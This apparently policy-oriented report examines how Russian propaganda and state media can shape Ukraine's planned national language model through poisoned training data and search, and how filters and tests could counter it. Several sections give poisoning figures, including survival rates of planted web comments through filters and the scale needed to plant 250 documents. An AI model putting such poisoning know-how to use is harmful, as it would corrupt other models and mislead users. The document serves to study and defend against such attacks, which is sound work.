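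Such documents can affect a commercial model only if they get into its training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in the comment sections of other people's websites would end up in training data. They worked with saved copies of pages and posted nothing on live sites.

An attempt has to pass three stages. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 crawled pages they examined. The software that pulls readable text out of a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Then came the filters that builders use to remove junk. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed basic rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check that they were in English, and 47.1% of those passed a quality test, which leaves 5.5%. The chance of passing every stage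 is the product:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

So about 13 in every 10,000 crawled pages could carry a planted comment into the training text. That is about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the open training collection whose filters the study used. At this rate, an attacker would have to try planting comments on roughly 186,000 pages to place 250 documents (250 ÷ 0.0013445).

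The estimate may be too high, because it ignores spam protection that is invisible in a saved page. It also relies on one set of filters, and commercial builders may use stricter ones. Some builders have a model rewrite web text before training, but this offers only partial protection. Rewriting removed planted gibberish and similar artificial strings, but about two thirds of planted claims kept their meaning. Propaganda gets through more easily than a crude attack because it looks like ordinary writing.

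### What survives fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations and safety examples with no planted text. The table shows how much more often the models preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did, when planted text made up 0.1% of the training data.

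| Model size (parameters) | Increase before fine-tuning | Increase after fine-tuning | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Larger models were just as easy to influence at first, but ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The difference between the two largest models is probably noise, as the test had only 20 questions for each pair of companies. The effect lasted better when the planted text was laid out as a conversation than when it had no question and answer labels. Unlabelled text is closer to what appears on a news site, and its effect on the largest model disappeared entirely.

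This is somewhat reassuring for a builder like Siaivo's. Even the small trial model has about three times as many parameters as the largest one tested here, and if the trend continues, fine-tuning should remove more of the effect. But reducing the planted text a hundredfold, to 0.001%, still left an effect of 2.3 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, nearly as much as the full amount did. Graf and colleagues also warn that attackers could more easily saturate languages with less text online. Ukrainian has far less than English, so the same number of planted pages would make up a larger share of it.

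### Triggers, settled beliefs and fresh claims

DFRLab reads the 250-document result too broadly, as if it showed how few articles could corrupt a model's answers in general. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the planted documents taught the model a response to a rare phrase that appeared nowhere else in the training text. However large the collection became, nothing in it taught the model a different response to that phrase.

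A propagandist who wants models to say that Ukraine staged the Bucha killings has a much harder job, because the models will also have been trained on news reports, UN findings, satellite analysis and survivors' accounts in many languages. Another 250 articles would be a tiny part of the training text about Bucha, and many of the existing articles that mention the staging claim refute it. The difficulty of making models favor Boeing or Airbus falls somewhere in between, since plenty of text discusses both but little of it establishes which is better.

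An invented story about an obscure official looks more like the rare phrase. If 11 Pravda sites carry the story and nobody else mentions it, a model that trains on them learns only one version. Data voids therefore matter in training as well as in search, and new, minor or local claims are the most open to poisoning. Because so much has been written about who started the war, that is probably among the safest questions a Ukrainian could ask a foreign model.

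However, training is a slow and uncertain way to spread new claims. A propagandist would have to wait months for builders to collect and filter the text and train a model on it, and by then the story may be stale. Search can deliver a page to a chatbot the day it appears, without any of the filters that Graf and colleagues describe.

Planted text is also easier to counter in search than in training, because an operator can block a website the same day, whereas removing a planted claim from a model may require expensive retraining. But blocking has limits, because the Pravda network keeps adding addresses. The Decoder reported that Copilot moved from citing Pravda sites to citing the network's posts on VKontakte. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in July that Gemini and other chatbots were still citing an outlet under EU sanctions.

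Propaganda also appears on sites that nobody would block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda articles among Wikipedia's sources. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results from January 2024 in nine languages, about half of them from searches worded in the Kremlin's terms. Pages supporting a Kremlin narrative made up 36% of the Russian results, 20% of the English and 15% of the Ukrainian. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of these pages because mainstream outlets also published them.

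All this weakens the argument that a national model would protect users from planted text. If Siaivo searches the open web, it will retrieve the same pages as ChatGPT. A curated set of sources would help, but the ministry could connect one to Gemini or any other capable model, as it already can in Diia. Siaivo's own training would protect users mainly against planted text that a foreign developer had failed to remove, but since Siaivo is built on Gemma, it inherits whatever Google missed.

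### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could settle much of the argument about search by asking the same chatbots the same questions on the same day and changing one thing at a time. They would choose a few hundred false claims and record how many reliable pages and how many Pravda pages covered each. They would then ask neutral, leading and malign questions in Ukrainian, Russian and English, first with normal web access and then with the Pravda sites blocked. The Pravda network would be causing the false answers if blocking its sites made those answers much rarer, but not if the chatbots then found the same claims in RT or on Telegram.

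The other missing number is how often people ask such questions, which companies would have to supply. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. That may be true, but only Google can check, and Ukrainians asking about last night's news may not be typical users.

Testing the effect of planted text in training data requires a different experiment, which Siaivo's developers are well placed to run. They could train two copies of their small model on the same Ukrainian text, adding Pravda articles to only one, and give both the same fine-tuning. They could then ask both copies, without web access, about famous events such as Bucha and about obscure claims that only the Pravda network had carried. A clear difference on the obscure claims would support Tsvok's warning, which now lacks such evidence. If the copies answered alike even when the developers added far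 more Pravda text than any crawl contains, the ministry's money would be better spent on reliable sources for search.

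## What filtering and choosing training data does to a model's answers

Siaivo's developers cannot change what Google trained Gemma on, but they can decide what text to add and what to leave out. Two teams have already explained how they removed Russian propaganda from their training text. Tilde's engineers in Latvia filtered TildeOpen's text by source and topic, while the volunteers who built Lapa, the independent Ukrainian model, filtered theirs by the claims it contained. Either kind of filter can also discard true statements, and the model's users would have no way of noticing.

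### TildeOpen: filtering by source and topic

TildeOpen has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. Most of its training text comes from large public collections of web pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step process for cleaning them.

The engineers first discarded all pages, in every language, from blacklisted web domains, including outlets under EU sanctions, sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator, and the Pravda network. Bergmanis and colleagues call compliance with the EU and Latvian restrictions a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. But the engineers also used custom lists of disinformation sites, which presumably covered more sites than the law required.

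The second step applied only to Russian, where the engineers still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western text. They sorted the documents into 200 topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds topics from which words tend to occur together. They then deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

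Tilde singled out Russian because of Russia's censorship laws. Since March 2022, people in Russia who publicly oppose the war have risked up to 15 years in prison, and another law restricts what they can say about LGBT people. Most Russian text online comes from people living under those laws, so what they publish about the war overrepresents the government's view. Tilde could not add articles that people had been too afraid to write, so it removed existing Russian articles from its training data.

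This is a good reason to distrust an average Russian page about the war, but a topic filter also removes the trustworthy pages. It removes articles about Bucha whether they come from a Kremlin columnist or from Meduza, whose journalists left Russia to report freely and now work from Riga. It would also remove a historian's study of Stalin's terror along with a textbook that excuses it. The filter even discards writing on these topics by Russian speakers in Latvia, Ukraine and Germany, who can criticise the Kremlin without going to prison. It would probably miss a sneer at Ukrainians in an article about another topic, such as football.

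Bergmanis and colleagues admit that the model may have lost some social and cultural nuance, for instance from forum discussions, because the filtering was so strict. They have not evaluated the model for political bias, partly because most established tests are in English and none of those they reviewed covers Latvian. Training was also too expensive for them to build a second model without the filter and compare the two. They therefore have no evidence that the filter made the model's answers about the war better or worse.

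Even after filtering, TildeOpen's training data contained 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, nearly three times as much as Ukrainian. The model should therefore write good Russian, but its training data included little Russian text about the war. If a Russian speaker in Daugavpils asks it who bombed the theatre in Mariupol, it will have to rely mostly on what it learned in other languages. It may do this well, and asking it the same questions in Russian, Latvian and English would be an easy way to check.

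### Lapa: filtering by claim

Yuriy Paniv, who leads the Lapa project, explained its filter in dev.ua's *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3*. The team started with propaganda claims and rebuttals that VoxCheck, a Ukrainian fact-checking project, had paired. It then used other language models to generate more pairs, so that each claim had one answer based on facts and another written from the propagandist's point of view.

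The team used the pairs to train a classifier, a small model that estimates how true or false a text is. The team then removed from Lapa's pretraining text whatever the classifier marked as propaganda. It also turned the claims into questions and used them, with the factual answers, as example conversations for fine-tuning. If a user asked whether Nazis run Ukraine, the model might then answer that far-right parties won about 2% of the vote in the 2019 parliamentary election.

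Those conversations reintroduce propaganda claims alongside their rebuttals during Lapa's fine-tuning. This fixes a problem that filtering can create, since a model that has never encountered a claim may respond poorly when a user repeats it. In principle, the classifier is also more precise than Tilde's topic filter, because it can keep Meduza's report on Bucha and remove a false claim from a respectable site.

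A classifier learns whatever distinguishes its true examples from its false ones. In a collection of Russian propaganda, nearly all the false claims will favour Russia, so the classifier may learn to treat criticism of Ukraine as a sign of falsehood. Unless the team added Ukrainian falsehoods, nothing in the training data taught the classifier to catch stories such as the "Ghost of Kyiv", a fighter ace whom Ukraine's air force acknowledged in 2022 to be a legend. Generating more pairs from the original ones would reproduce the imbalance.

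Lapa's developers also scored text for how manipulative it was, which is different from whether it was false. For *Carousel of Emotions*, the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty trained a model to find manipulation on Telegram by looking for emotional language, without analysing what the posts claimed. Such a model could flag a bereaved mother's accurate account of a missile strike and miss a calmly worded lie from the Russian defence ministry. Lapa's scorer may work differently, and researchers can check because the team has published it.

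The Lapa LLM team says it has released about 25 datasets along with its filtering methods. Its *Release of SOTA Ukrainian LLM and Datasets* includes tens of millions of rows of pretraining text, sorted into higher and lower quality, and a set of about 5,100 rows called "antipropaganda-safe". In its release announcement, the team says the filtering was effective in tests on propaganda questions, but gives no scores.

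*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026), an outside test with less favourable results, compared Google's unmodified Gemma 3 with three adaptations of it: Lapa, the Bulgarian-built MamayLM and the Russian-oriented Saiga. It tested the models in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten disputed wartime narratives, such as those about Crimea and Bucha. In one format, the model had to divide 100% between two opposing positions. The Ukrainian-oriented model, apparently Lapa, resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly.

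Lapa also differs from Gemma in its tokenizer, added text and fine-tuning, so this does not show that its filter failed. The format of the questions affected the results too, and few people ask a chatbot to give its view of Crimea in percentages. But the result does undermine the assumption that a model built for Ukrainians will resist Russian propaganda in every language. If Lapa's rebuttals were mostly in Ukrainian, they may have had less effect on its answers in Russian.

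The filter could also apply only to the text that Lapa's developers added, about 35 billion tokens. By Paniv's account, Google had already trained the model on 6 trillion, so the added text was less than 1% of the total.

### Six studies of state-controlled media

The best evidence that government-controlled text changes a model's answers comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies of state-coordinated media, their term for news that a government has scripted or curated. The studies provide different kinds of evidence.

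| Study | Method | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compared 189 million Chinese documents in an open training collection with state-coordinated news | 1.64% matched | Descriptive |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of that news | Models completed 3% to almost 10% of them | Indirect sign that the text was in their training data |
| 3 | Trained a small open model further on different kinds of Chinese text | After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government nearly 80% of the time | Causal, for that model |
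| 4 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Human raters found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time | Causal for the language of the question, not for state media |
| 5 | Repeated the comparison with real users' questions | Same pattern | As in study 4 |
| 6 | Compared answers about 37 countries in their own languages and in English | Answers in the local language were more pro-government where the press was less free | Correlational |

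In study 1, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with two sets of articles. One set was 530,694 newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts, and the other was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, as many as 24% matched. Tilde also used CulturaX for its European languages.

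Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, because other websites had copied the text. A blacklist of domains, like the one in Tilde's first step, would have missed most of these documents. Tonneau and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared a list of known propaganda sites with Russian-language search results.

State text was also much more common than text from Chinese Wikipedia, a more neutral source. Waight and colleagues found about 41 times as many documents matching state text as documents from Wikipedia's own site. That ratio leaves out Wikipedia text copied onto other sites. When they searched for those copies in the same way, the ratio was 12 to one.

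### What happened when researchers added state media

Study 3 is the only one of the six that changed a model's training data and measured the effect. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training text. They trained one copy further on news the government had scripted, another on state-controlled news it had not scripted, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. The two sets of news covered similar topics in the same years. They then gave all the copies the same fine-tuning in English.

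Waight and colleagues asked each copy 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of the original model. A score of 50% would mean no difference. All three kinds of text raised the score, so part of the effect came simply from adding Chinese text, but scripted news raised it the most.

The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how large the change could be. The original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democratic country. The copy trained on unscripted state news also answered no, but described China's political system as a hybrid.

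The experiment differs from how a company such as OpenAI trains a model. The model saw the state media last, when new text tends to have more influence, and it had seen little other Chinese text that could counter the state media. Waight and colleagues also updated the model with a method that takes less computation than full training. They repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1, but say they do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

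Waight and colleagues' experiment is a much closer match for Siaivo, because Kyivstar's engineers are also adding text to an existing open model, in a language with far less available text than English, and fine-tuning it afterwards. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed most of the effect of planted text in their larger models. The government slant in Waight and colleagues' model remained after fine-tuning, probably because all of the text they had added was state news, rather than a tiny fraction of it.

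### Commercial models and other countries

Studies 4 and 5 tested for the same pattern in commercial models, whose training data outsiders cannot change. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with one answer translated so that they could not tell which was which. They usually found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China. For questions not about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

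Larger models did not do better. Another model, used as a judge, rated GPT-4o's answer to the Chinese prompt as the more favourable one 84% of the time, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Several of the commercial models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

These studies show that the language of a question affects the answer, but they don't show why. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China than people who write in English, even when no official has told them what to write. Study 3 makes it more plausible that state control is part of the explanation, because scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. But it cannot show how much of the difference in GPT-4o's answers comes from state media.

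Study 6 widened the comparison to countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live, including Ukraine and Latvia. Russia is not among them, presumably because too many Russian speakers live elsewhere. Countries with a less free press also differ in other ways that could affect a model, such as how much text they put online. Waight and colleagues did rule out the possibility that some languages just sound more positive, by asking about the United States and China in each language.

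Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence fits all the results best. This seems right for China, where they could trace text from a government script into a training dataset and then change a model by training it on more of that text. The evidence for other countries is weaker. Most of the commercial models they tested are also old, though they repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 with the newest models available when the paper came out.

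### The enemy's state media and Ukraine's own archives

Nobody has run the same experiment with Russian or Ukrainian state text, so applying these results to Ukraine is an inference. Still, the results support filtering Russian state media. In study 3, the slant from Chinese scripted news carried over most strongly into languages that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese. Russian and Ukrainian share most of their alphabet and many words, so a slant in Russian text could affect answers in Ukrainian too.

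The same reasoning is a warning to a government that trains a model on its own texts. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text online and that few people use elsewhere. Ukrainian ministries constantly repeat the same wording in their press releases, and Ukrainian is largely such a language. Whether the ministries also produce enough text to have this influence depends on how much of Siaivo's training text comes from the state.

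If government text makes up a large share of the training data, Siaivo's answers could favour the government more without anyone intending it. An engineer who would refuse to write a training conversation praising the defence ministry might produce much the same result by adding a million of its press releases. A filter for falsehood would not prevent this, because no individual document would need to be false.

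Ukraine's archives, however, differ greatly from Chinese scripted news. razomua.media's *70,000 Books from Archives and Zero Budget Hryvnias* describes a collection of books, and other archive material includes old administrative records that have little to do with today's government. Much of the twentieth-century material comes from Soviet institutions. In 1933, Soviet officials publicly denied the famine that was killing millions of Ukrainians, so a model trained carelessly on Soviet newspapers from these archives could learn to repeat that denial.

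Texty and the research organisation OpenBabylon tested 27 open models on questions about Ukraine and considered Soviet-era sources a likely cause of some of the bad answers, according to scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine*. But deleting Soviet documents from the training data would be a mistake, since historians have used secret reports from the same period to prove what happened. Attaching a short note to each document with its date, author and the censorship under which it appeared would be better, because the model would then learn the context along with the text.

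The ministry can also balance official text with material from media, companies and civil society, which it requests in *Looking for data and experts to develop the Ukrainian Large Language Model*, but it may have to pay for some of the best material. Waight and colleagues note that state outlets often leave their articles free to read, whereas many independent newspapers charge for access and some sue AI companies that use their work. A builder who takes whatever is free will therefore tend to collect too much government text. Buying the archives of newspapers that investigate Ukrainian corruption might improve Siaivo's honesty more than adding another terabyte of official documents.

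### How to tell whether a filter removes falsehood or dissent

A list of propaganda claims usually mixes plain falsehoods with disputed opinions. Tonneau and colleagues used search questions such as whether Ukraine is part of Russia and not a state, whether NATO's expansion provoked the invasion, and whether Ukraine suppresses Russian language and culture. The first question has a clear answer, but scholars disagree about NATO's role. On language, the Kremlin's claims of persecution are grossly exaggerated, but the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's legal advisory body, has criticised parts of Ukraine's language law. A filter that removed every page resembling those claims might also remove the commission's opinion.

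Builders can make this problem worse by treating truth and national values as a single goal. According to dev.ua, Lapa's developers listed a focus on Ukrainian values and automatic filtering of propaganda together under "cultural coherence", but an accurate article can still offend most Ukrainians' values.

Outsiders could test a filter by giving it four kinds of text, with an example of each in the table.

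| | Welcome to Kyiv | Unwelcome to Kyiv |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | A missile fired from separatist-held territory destroyed flight MH17 | The missile that killed two people in Przewodów was probably Ukrainian |
| False | The Ghost of Kyiv was a real pilot who shot down dozens of Russian planes | Ukraine staged the killings in Bucha |

A filter for falsehood should remove the bottom row, while a filter for loyalty would remove the right-hand column. The most informative measurement is the difference between the removal rates for welcome and unwelcome articles that are well supported. A filter that discarded 5% of the welcome ones and 30% of the unwelcome ones would be removing dissent, whatever its builders intended. With 400 articles of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than seven percentage points. The articles would need to be similar in length and style,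 so that differences such as angry language did not cause the gap.

Tilde's topic filter would probably show only a small gap, because it would remove most Russian articles of all four kinds. That would be impartial, but it would also discard a lot of accurate reporting. The test should therefore also count how much well-supported text a filter removes.

A second test would examine the model's answers. Researchers could write several hundred questions whose best-supported answers embarrass the Ukrainian government, on subjects such as the Kostiantynivka market strike or abuses at draft offices, and as many whose answers embarrass Russia. They could then put all the questions to Siaivo and to the version of Gemma it is based on. If both models did equally well on the questions that embarrass Russia, but Gemma got 80% of those that embarrass Ukraine right and Siaivo only 60%, the likely cause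 would be something the Ukrainian team added or removed. This test needs no second training run, which Tilde could not afford, because Google has already published Gemma.

To find out whether the filter itself was responsible, the developers would need to train two copies of the model, one with the filter and one without, and keep everything else the same, as in the experiment for planted text. They should question both copies in Ukrainian, Russian and English, since Kamińska and Klynina's results suggest that a model can do well in one language and badly in another.

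Comparing a model's answers across languages can also help locate the cause of a slant. Waight and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of their questions, in English as well as Chinese. A slant that appears mainly in one language may come from the text available in that language, while one that appears in every language more likely reflects the builder's choices. This is only a rough guide, because a builder's collection of text can also be one-sided in every language.

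*Defending against LLM Propaganda* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 contested historical events from 45 countries as test material, each with a factual account and a revisionist one. A wartime version of the test could use the same format, as long as it included events that the builder's own government had been wrong about.

### What Ukraine's leaderboard tests

The Ukrainian LLM Leaderboard, the ministry's ranking of models by their command of Ukrainian, has no test of this kind. Among the tests that InternetUA lists, ZNO-Eval comes closest to covering disputed subjects. It uses questions from Ukraine's school-leaving exams, including history. A high score shows that a model knows the curriculum, but not what it would say if the curriculum or the ministry were wrong.

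The omission matters because the ministry presents the leaderboard as a basis for choosing models for government apps. A model could rank first even if its answers to pupils included claims that the Bucha killings were staged or that no Ukrainian missile has ever gone astray. dev.ua's *Lapa LLM developers have created a leaderboard* reported in December 2025 that Lapa's developers, who built the first version with the MamayLM team, planned to add measures of "model ethics". An ethics module was still a planned addition when the ministry launched the national version eight months later. "Ethics" could mean anything from avoiding insults to telling the truth about casualties.

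Paniv and his colleague Dmytro Chaplynskyi wrote the rules for the leaderboard, which ranks Paniv's own model, Lapa. Lapa's team had also used the same method while training the model. Paniv and Chaplynskyi have published the results, code and test data, which limits the harm from this conflict of interest because anyone can repeat the measurements.

Questions about the war would need more protection, because builders can train their models on any test they have seen. Paniv gave dev.ua a harmless example. He likes to test new models by asking "Who holds this district?", a joke in Ukraine, and he understands that a MamayLM developer added the question to that model's training data. If the ministry's engineers knew all the questions about unwelcome facts in advance, they could fix those answers and leave similar ones wrong. An outside group should write the questions and keep some of them secret.

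### Publishing the model and its data

The ministry plans to release Siaivo after a validation phase, according to Digital State's *Ukraine moves toward a sovereign AI model*. That would normally mean publishing the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers could then question Siaivo without the ministry's hidden instructions and compare it with Gemma.

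With the weights, outsiders could find bad answers, but they could not see what the developers had left out of the training text. If Siaivo lacked information about the Kostiantynivka strike, outsiders could not tell whether a filter had removed the reports or nobody had collected them. To find out, they would need the training data or at least a good description of it.

Paniv makes a similar case for publishing Lapa's datasets. He told dev.ua that nobody could check Google's trillions of tokens by hand, but that other researchers can examine the text his team added. At 35 billion tokens, that text is also too long to read in full, but researchers can search it for a subject such as Przewodów and see which accounts remain after filtering.

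Siaivo's developers would find it harder to publish all their training data, because newspapers and authors own some of the text and the law protects some of the archives. But copyright does not prevent them from listing their sources and how much text came from each. Providers of general-purpose models in the EU already have to publish a summary of their training content, and Tilde described its data partly for that reason. Even Tilde's account omits the keywords used to identify the deleted topics, though it names their themes.

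A more serious objection is that publishing a filter would help Russian propagandists write text that gets past it. The ministry could avoid most of that risk by giving the filter only to trusted outside examiners. It could also let them draw a random sample of 1,000 rejected documents and publish the titles and sources. A reader could check that list in an hour to see whether the filter removed articles from RT or from Meduza.

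## What research on wartime propaganda says about falsehood and candour

People who want a patriotic model often assume that unwelcome facts weaken a country at war, while those who want a model to follow the evidence often assume that citizens eventually lose trust in a state that lies to them. Wars since 1914 provide some evidence on both assumptions, but less than either side tends to suggest, because researchers have rarely compared a false message with a candid one about the same event.

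### Atrocity stories from the First World War

In *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell wrote that the warring governments had tried to stir up hatred of the enemy, keep their allies, win over neutral countries and demoralise the other side. He advised propagandists, on practical rather than moral grounds, to avoid any falsehood likely to be exposed before it has had its effect. By that rule, a propagandist might spread a false rumour about next week's attack but should not falsify the death toll in a war that lasts for years.

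Arthur Ponsonby, a British member of parliament who had opposed the First World War, published *Falsehood in War-Time*, a catalogue of invented stories, in 1928. The most notorious story dates from April 1917, when *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* reported that Germany was boiling down its own dead soldiers for fat. They relied on a German article about a plant that processed *Kadaver*, a word that normally means animal carcasses. In 1925 the British foreign secretary told parliament that he accepted Germany's denial.

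Ponsonby's book is not a reliable guide either. The historian Adrian Gregory, in *The Last Great War* (2008), treats it as propaganda itself. One of its most quoted examples, in which newspapers in several countries gradually distort a report about church bells in Antwerp, seems to have begun as a German satire on the Allied press. The reaction against invented atrocities also discredited reports of real ones. German troops killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France in 1914, as John Horne and Alan Kramer established in *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001), but between the wars many British and American readers came to think the atrocity stories were all a hoax.

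These exposed lies are often said to have made people doubt the first reports of the Holocaust, and there is good documentary evidence that this happened in some cases. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that reports of gas chambers reminded him of the corpse-factory story. He added that this lie had led people to dismiss true accounts of German crimes, but he wrongly dismissed the gas chamber reports himself. In January 1943 Gallup asked Americans about reports that two million Jews had been killed. Only 47% believed them, and 29% thought they were a rumour.

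Walter Laqueur, in *The Terrible Secret* (1980), and Deborah Lipstadt, in *Beyond Belief* (1986), both count the memory of false atrocity stories from the earlier war as one of several causes of that doubt. The crime also had no precedent, reporters could not visit the camps, and antisemitism made some officials and editors reluctant to give the reports prominence. Historians cannot tell how much the false stories contributed, because they cannot observe how people in 1943 would have responded if the corpse factory story had never circulated. They therefore support the claim that the old lies did harm, but not the stronger claim that people would otherwise have believed the reports.

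The debunkers deserve some of the blame too. A reader of Ponsonby could easily conclude that atrocity stories are always false, when the lesson should have been to ask for evidence. If Siaivo ever repeated an invented Russian crime, the Kremlin would likewise use the exposure to discredit the true accounts of Bucha.

### The BBC's accuracy and Britain's secret stations

Before the Second World War the BBC news editor R. T. Clark argued that the way to strengthen people's morale was to tell them the truth, "even if the truth is horrible". The government came to a similar view about broadcasts to the enemy. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) quotes a British directive on propaganda to Italy from September 1940, which said that Italians were starved of truth and told broadcasters to "first and foremost give them facts".

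Historians generally agree that Italians trusted the BBC, though a survey from late 1943 found less trust than its reputation suggests. Social scientists working for the Allied forces surveyed people in Sicily, which the Allies had just captured. 61% had listened to the BBC, on average 18 times a month. But only 22% named it as the most credible station, against 47% for Radio Palermo, which the Allied forces ran on the island. Some Sicilians may have told the occupiers' researchers what they wanted to hear. The most informative result is probably that 42% named Italian state radio and the German stations as the least credible, since those stations had spent years claiming victories.

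The BBC's accuracy had limits. On 15 September 1940, during the Battle of Britain, the Air Ministry announced that British pilots had shot down 185 German aircraft, and the BBC broadcast the figure. The real number was about 60. Different pilots had claimed the same aircraft in good faith, and nobody in London had much reason to check. The BBC also kept silent when the government told it to. German bombers sank the troopship *Lancastria* in June 1940, killing several thousand people, and Churchill suppressed the news. British newspapers reported the sinking more than a month later, after an American paper broke the story.

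The BBC was not independent of British policy either. Its Italian service had close dealings with the Foreign Office and spoke for a country that was bombing and invading Italy as well as freeing it. *London Calling Italy* (Lo Biundo, 2017) describes the service as the voice of both an occupier and a liberator, though Italians remember it as the liberator's voice.

At the same time, another part of the British government was lying to the enemy on the radio. In 1941 the journalist Sefton Delmer started a station called Gustav Siegfried Eins. Its main speaker, "the Chief", posed as a loyal German army man disgusted by corrupt Nazi officials. A later station, Soldatensender Calais, pretended to be a German station for the troops. It broadcast dance music, sports results and a good deal of accurate war news, and Delmer's team hid false stories among them. Delmer insisted that his staff never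 lie by accident, because a careless error could give the station away.

Britain, sometimes cited as proof that a state can be candid and deceitful at the same time, kept the two apart. Its secret stations never used the BBC's name, addressed German troops and civilians rather than British voters, and closed when the war ended. Even so, Delmer called his memoir *Black Boomerang* because he feared that his tales of decent army officers at odds with the Nazis had helped Germans excuse their army afterwards. A public chatbot that mixed candour and deceit would do so under one name and to one set of users, who could not tell which answers were candid.

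### Measured effects of broadcasting

To measure what a broadcast changed, economists and political scientists compare places that could receive the station with similar places that could not, for example because a hill blocked the signal. Audience figures and memoirs cannot show these effects.

Only some parts of Ukraine could pick up Russian analogue television in 2014. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, used those differences in reception, along with detailed election results and their own survey, to study that year's presidential and parliamentary elections. Pro-Russian candidates and parties did substantially better where the signal was available. The channels seem to have changed people's minds rather than just bringing more pro-Russian voters to the polls.

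The effect of Russian television on Ukrainians depended heavily on what they already thought. In *When does Russian propaganda work*, Peisakhin and Rozenas explain that it worked best on viewers who leaned towards Russia and could push those on the other side further away, which left Ukrainians more polarised. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found something similar in Nazi Germany, where radio propaganda was more effective in places with a history of antisemitism and backfired in places without one.

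Some of what those Russian channels broadcast was plainly false. In July 2014, between the two elections, Channel One ran an interview with a woman who said that Ukrainian soldiers had crucified a small boy in Sloviansk. Reporters found no evidence of this. (Allied newspapers had told a similar story about a Canadian soldier in 1915.) But the channels also carried selective true reports, talk shows and films, and the study compares people who could receive this whole mix with people who could not. It shows that slanted television won votes, but it is unknown whether an equally one-sided channel without the invented stories would have won as many.

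Serbian radio had the opposite effect in Croatia from the one propagandists usually want. The public station was made for listeners in Serbia, but its signal crossed the border. *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) reports that many Croats tuned in for the non-political programmes. A decade after the war, villages that could receive the station gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalists and had more graffiti insulting Serbs. In a laboratory experiment, hearing Serbian radio also made Croats more hostile to Serbs.

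In this case, broadcasting clearly caused a backlash. The study does not separate the effect of false statements from that of an offensive tone, and the tone alone could have been enough. The finding still matters for a government that trains its model to address patriots, because it cannot choose who reads the answers. Siaivo's Russian-language answers will reach undecided readers in Donetsk as well as supporters in Dnipro.

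During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Rwanda is hilly, so neighbouring villages often differed in whether they could hear it. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared reception with the number of people later prosecuted for the killings in each village, and attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or a tenth of the violence, to the station. More of the militia violence came about indirectly than through direct listening, as people in villages that could hear RTLM drew in people in villages that could not.

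Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed some 200 convicted perpetrators, had argued in 2007 that the radio's role was smaller and more conditional than most accounts claimed. Much of the violence began before the most extreme broadcasts, and many of the men he met joined because officials or neighbours came to their door. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out that both findings can be right. Straus held that the broadcasts took on meaning only within a wider campaign of violence, so comparing villages within that campaign cannot refute him. Another objection is that radio reception in an area does not show that people there listened. Many households had no radio, and others may have heard RTLM in a bar or not at all.

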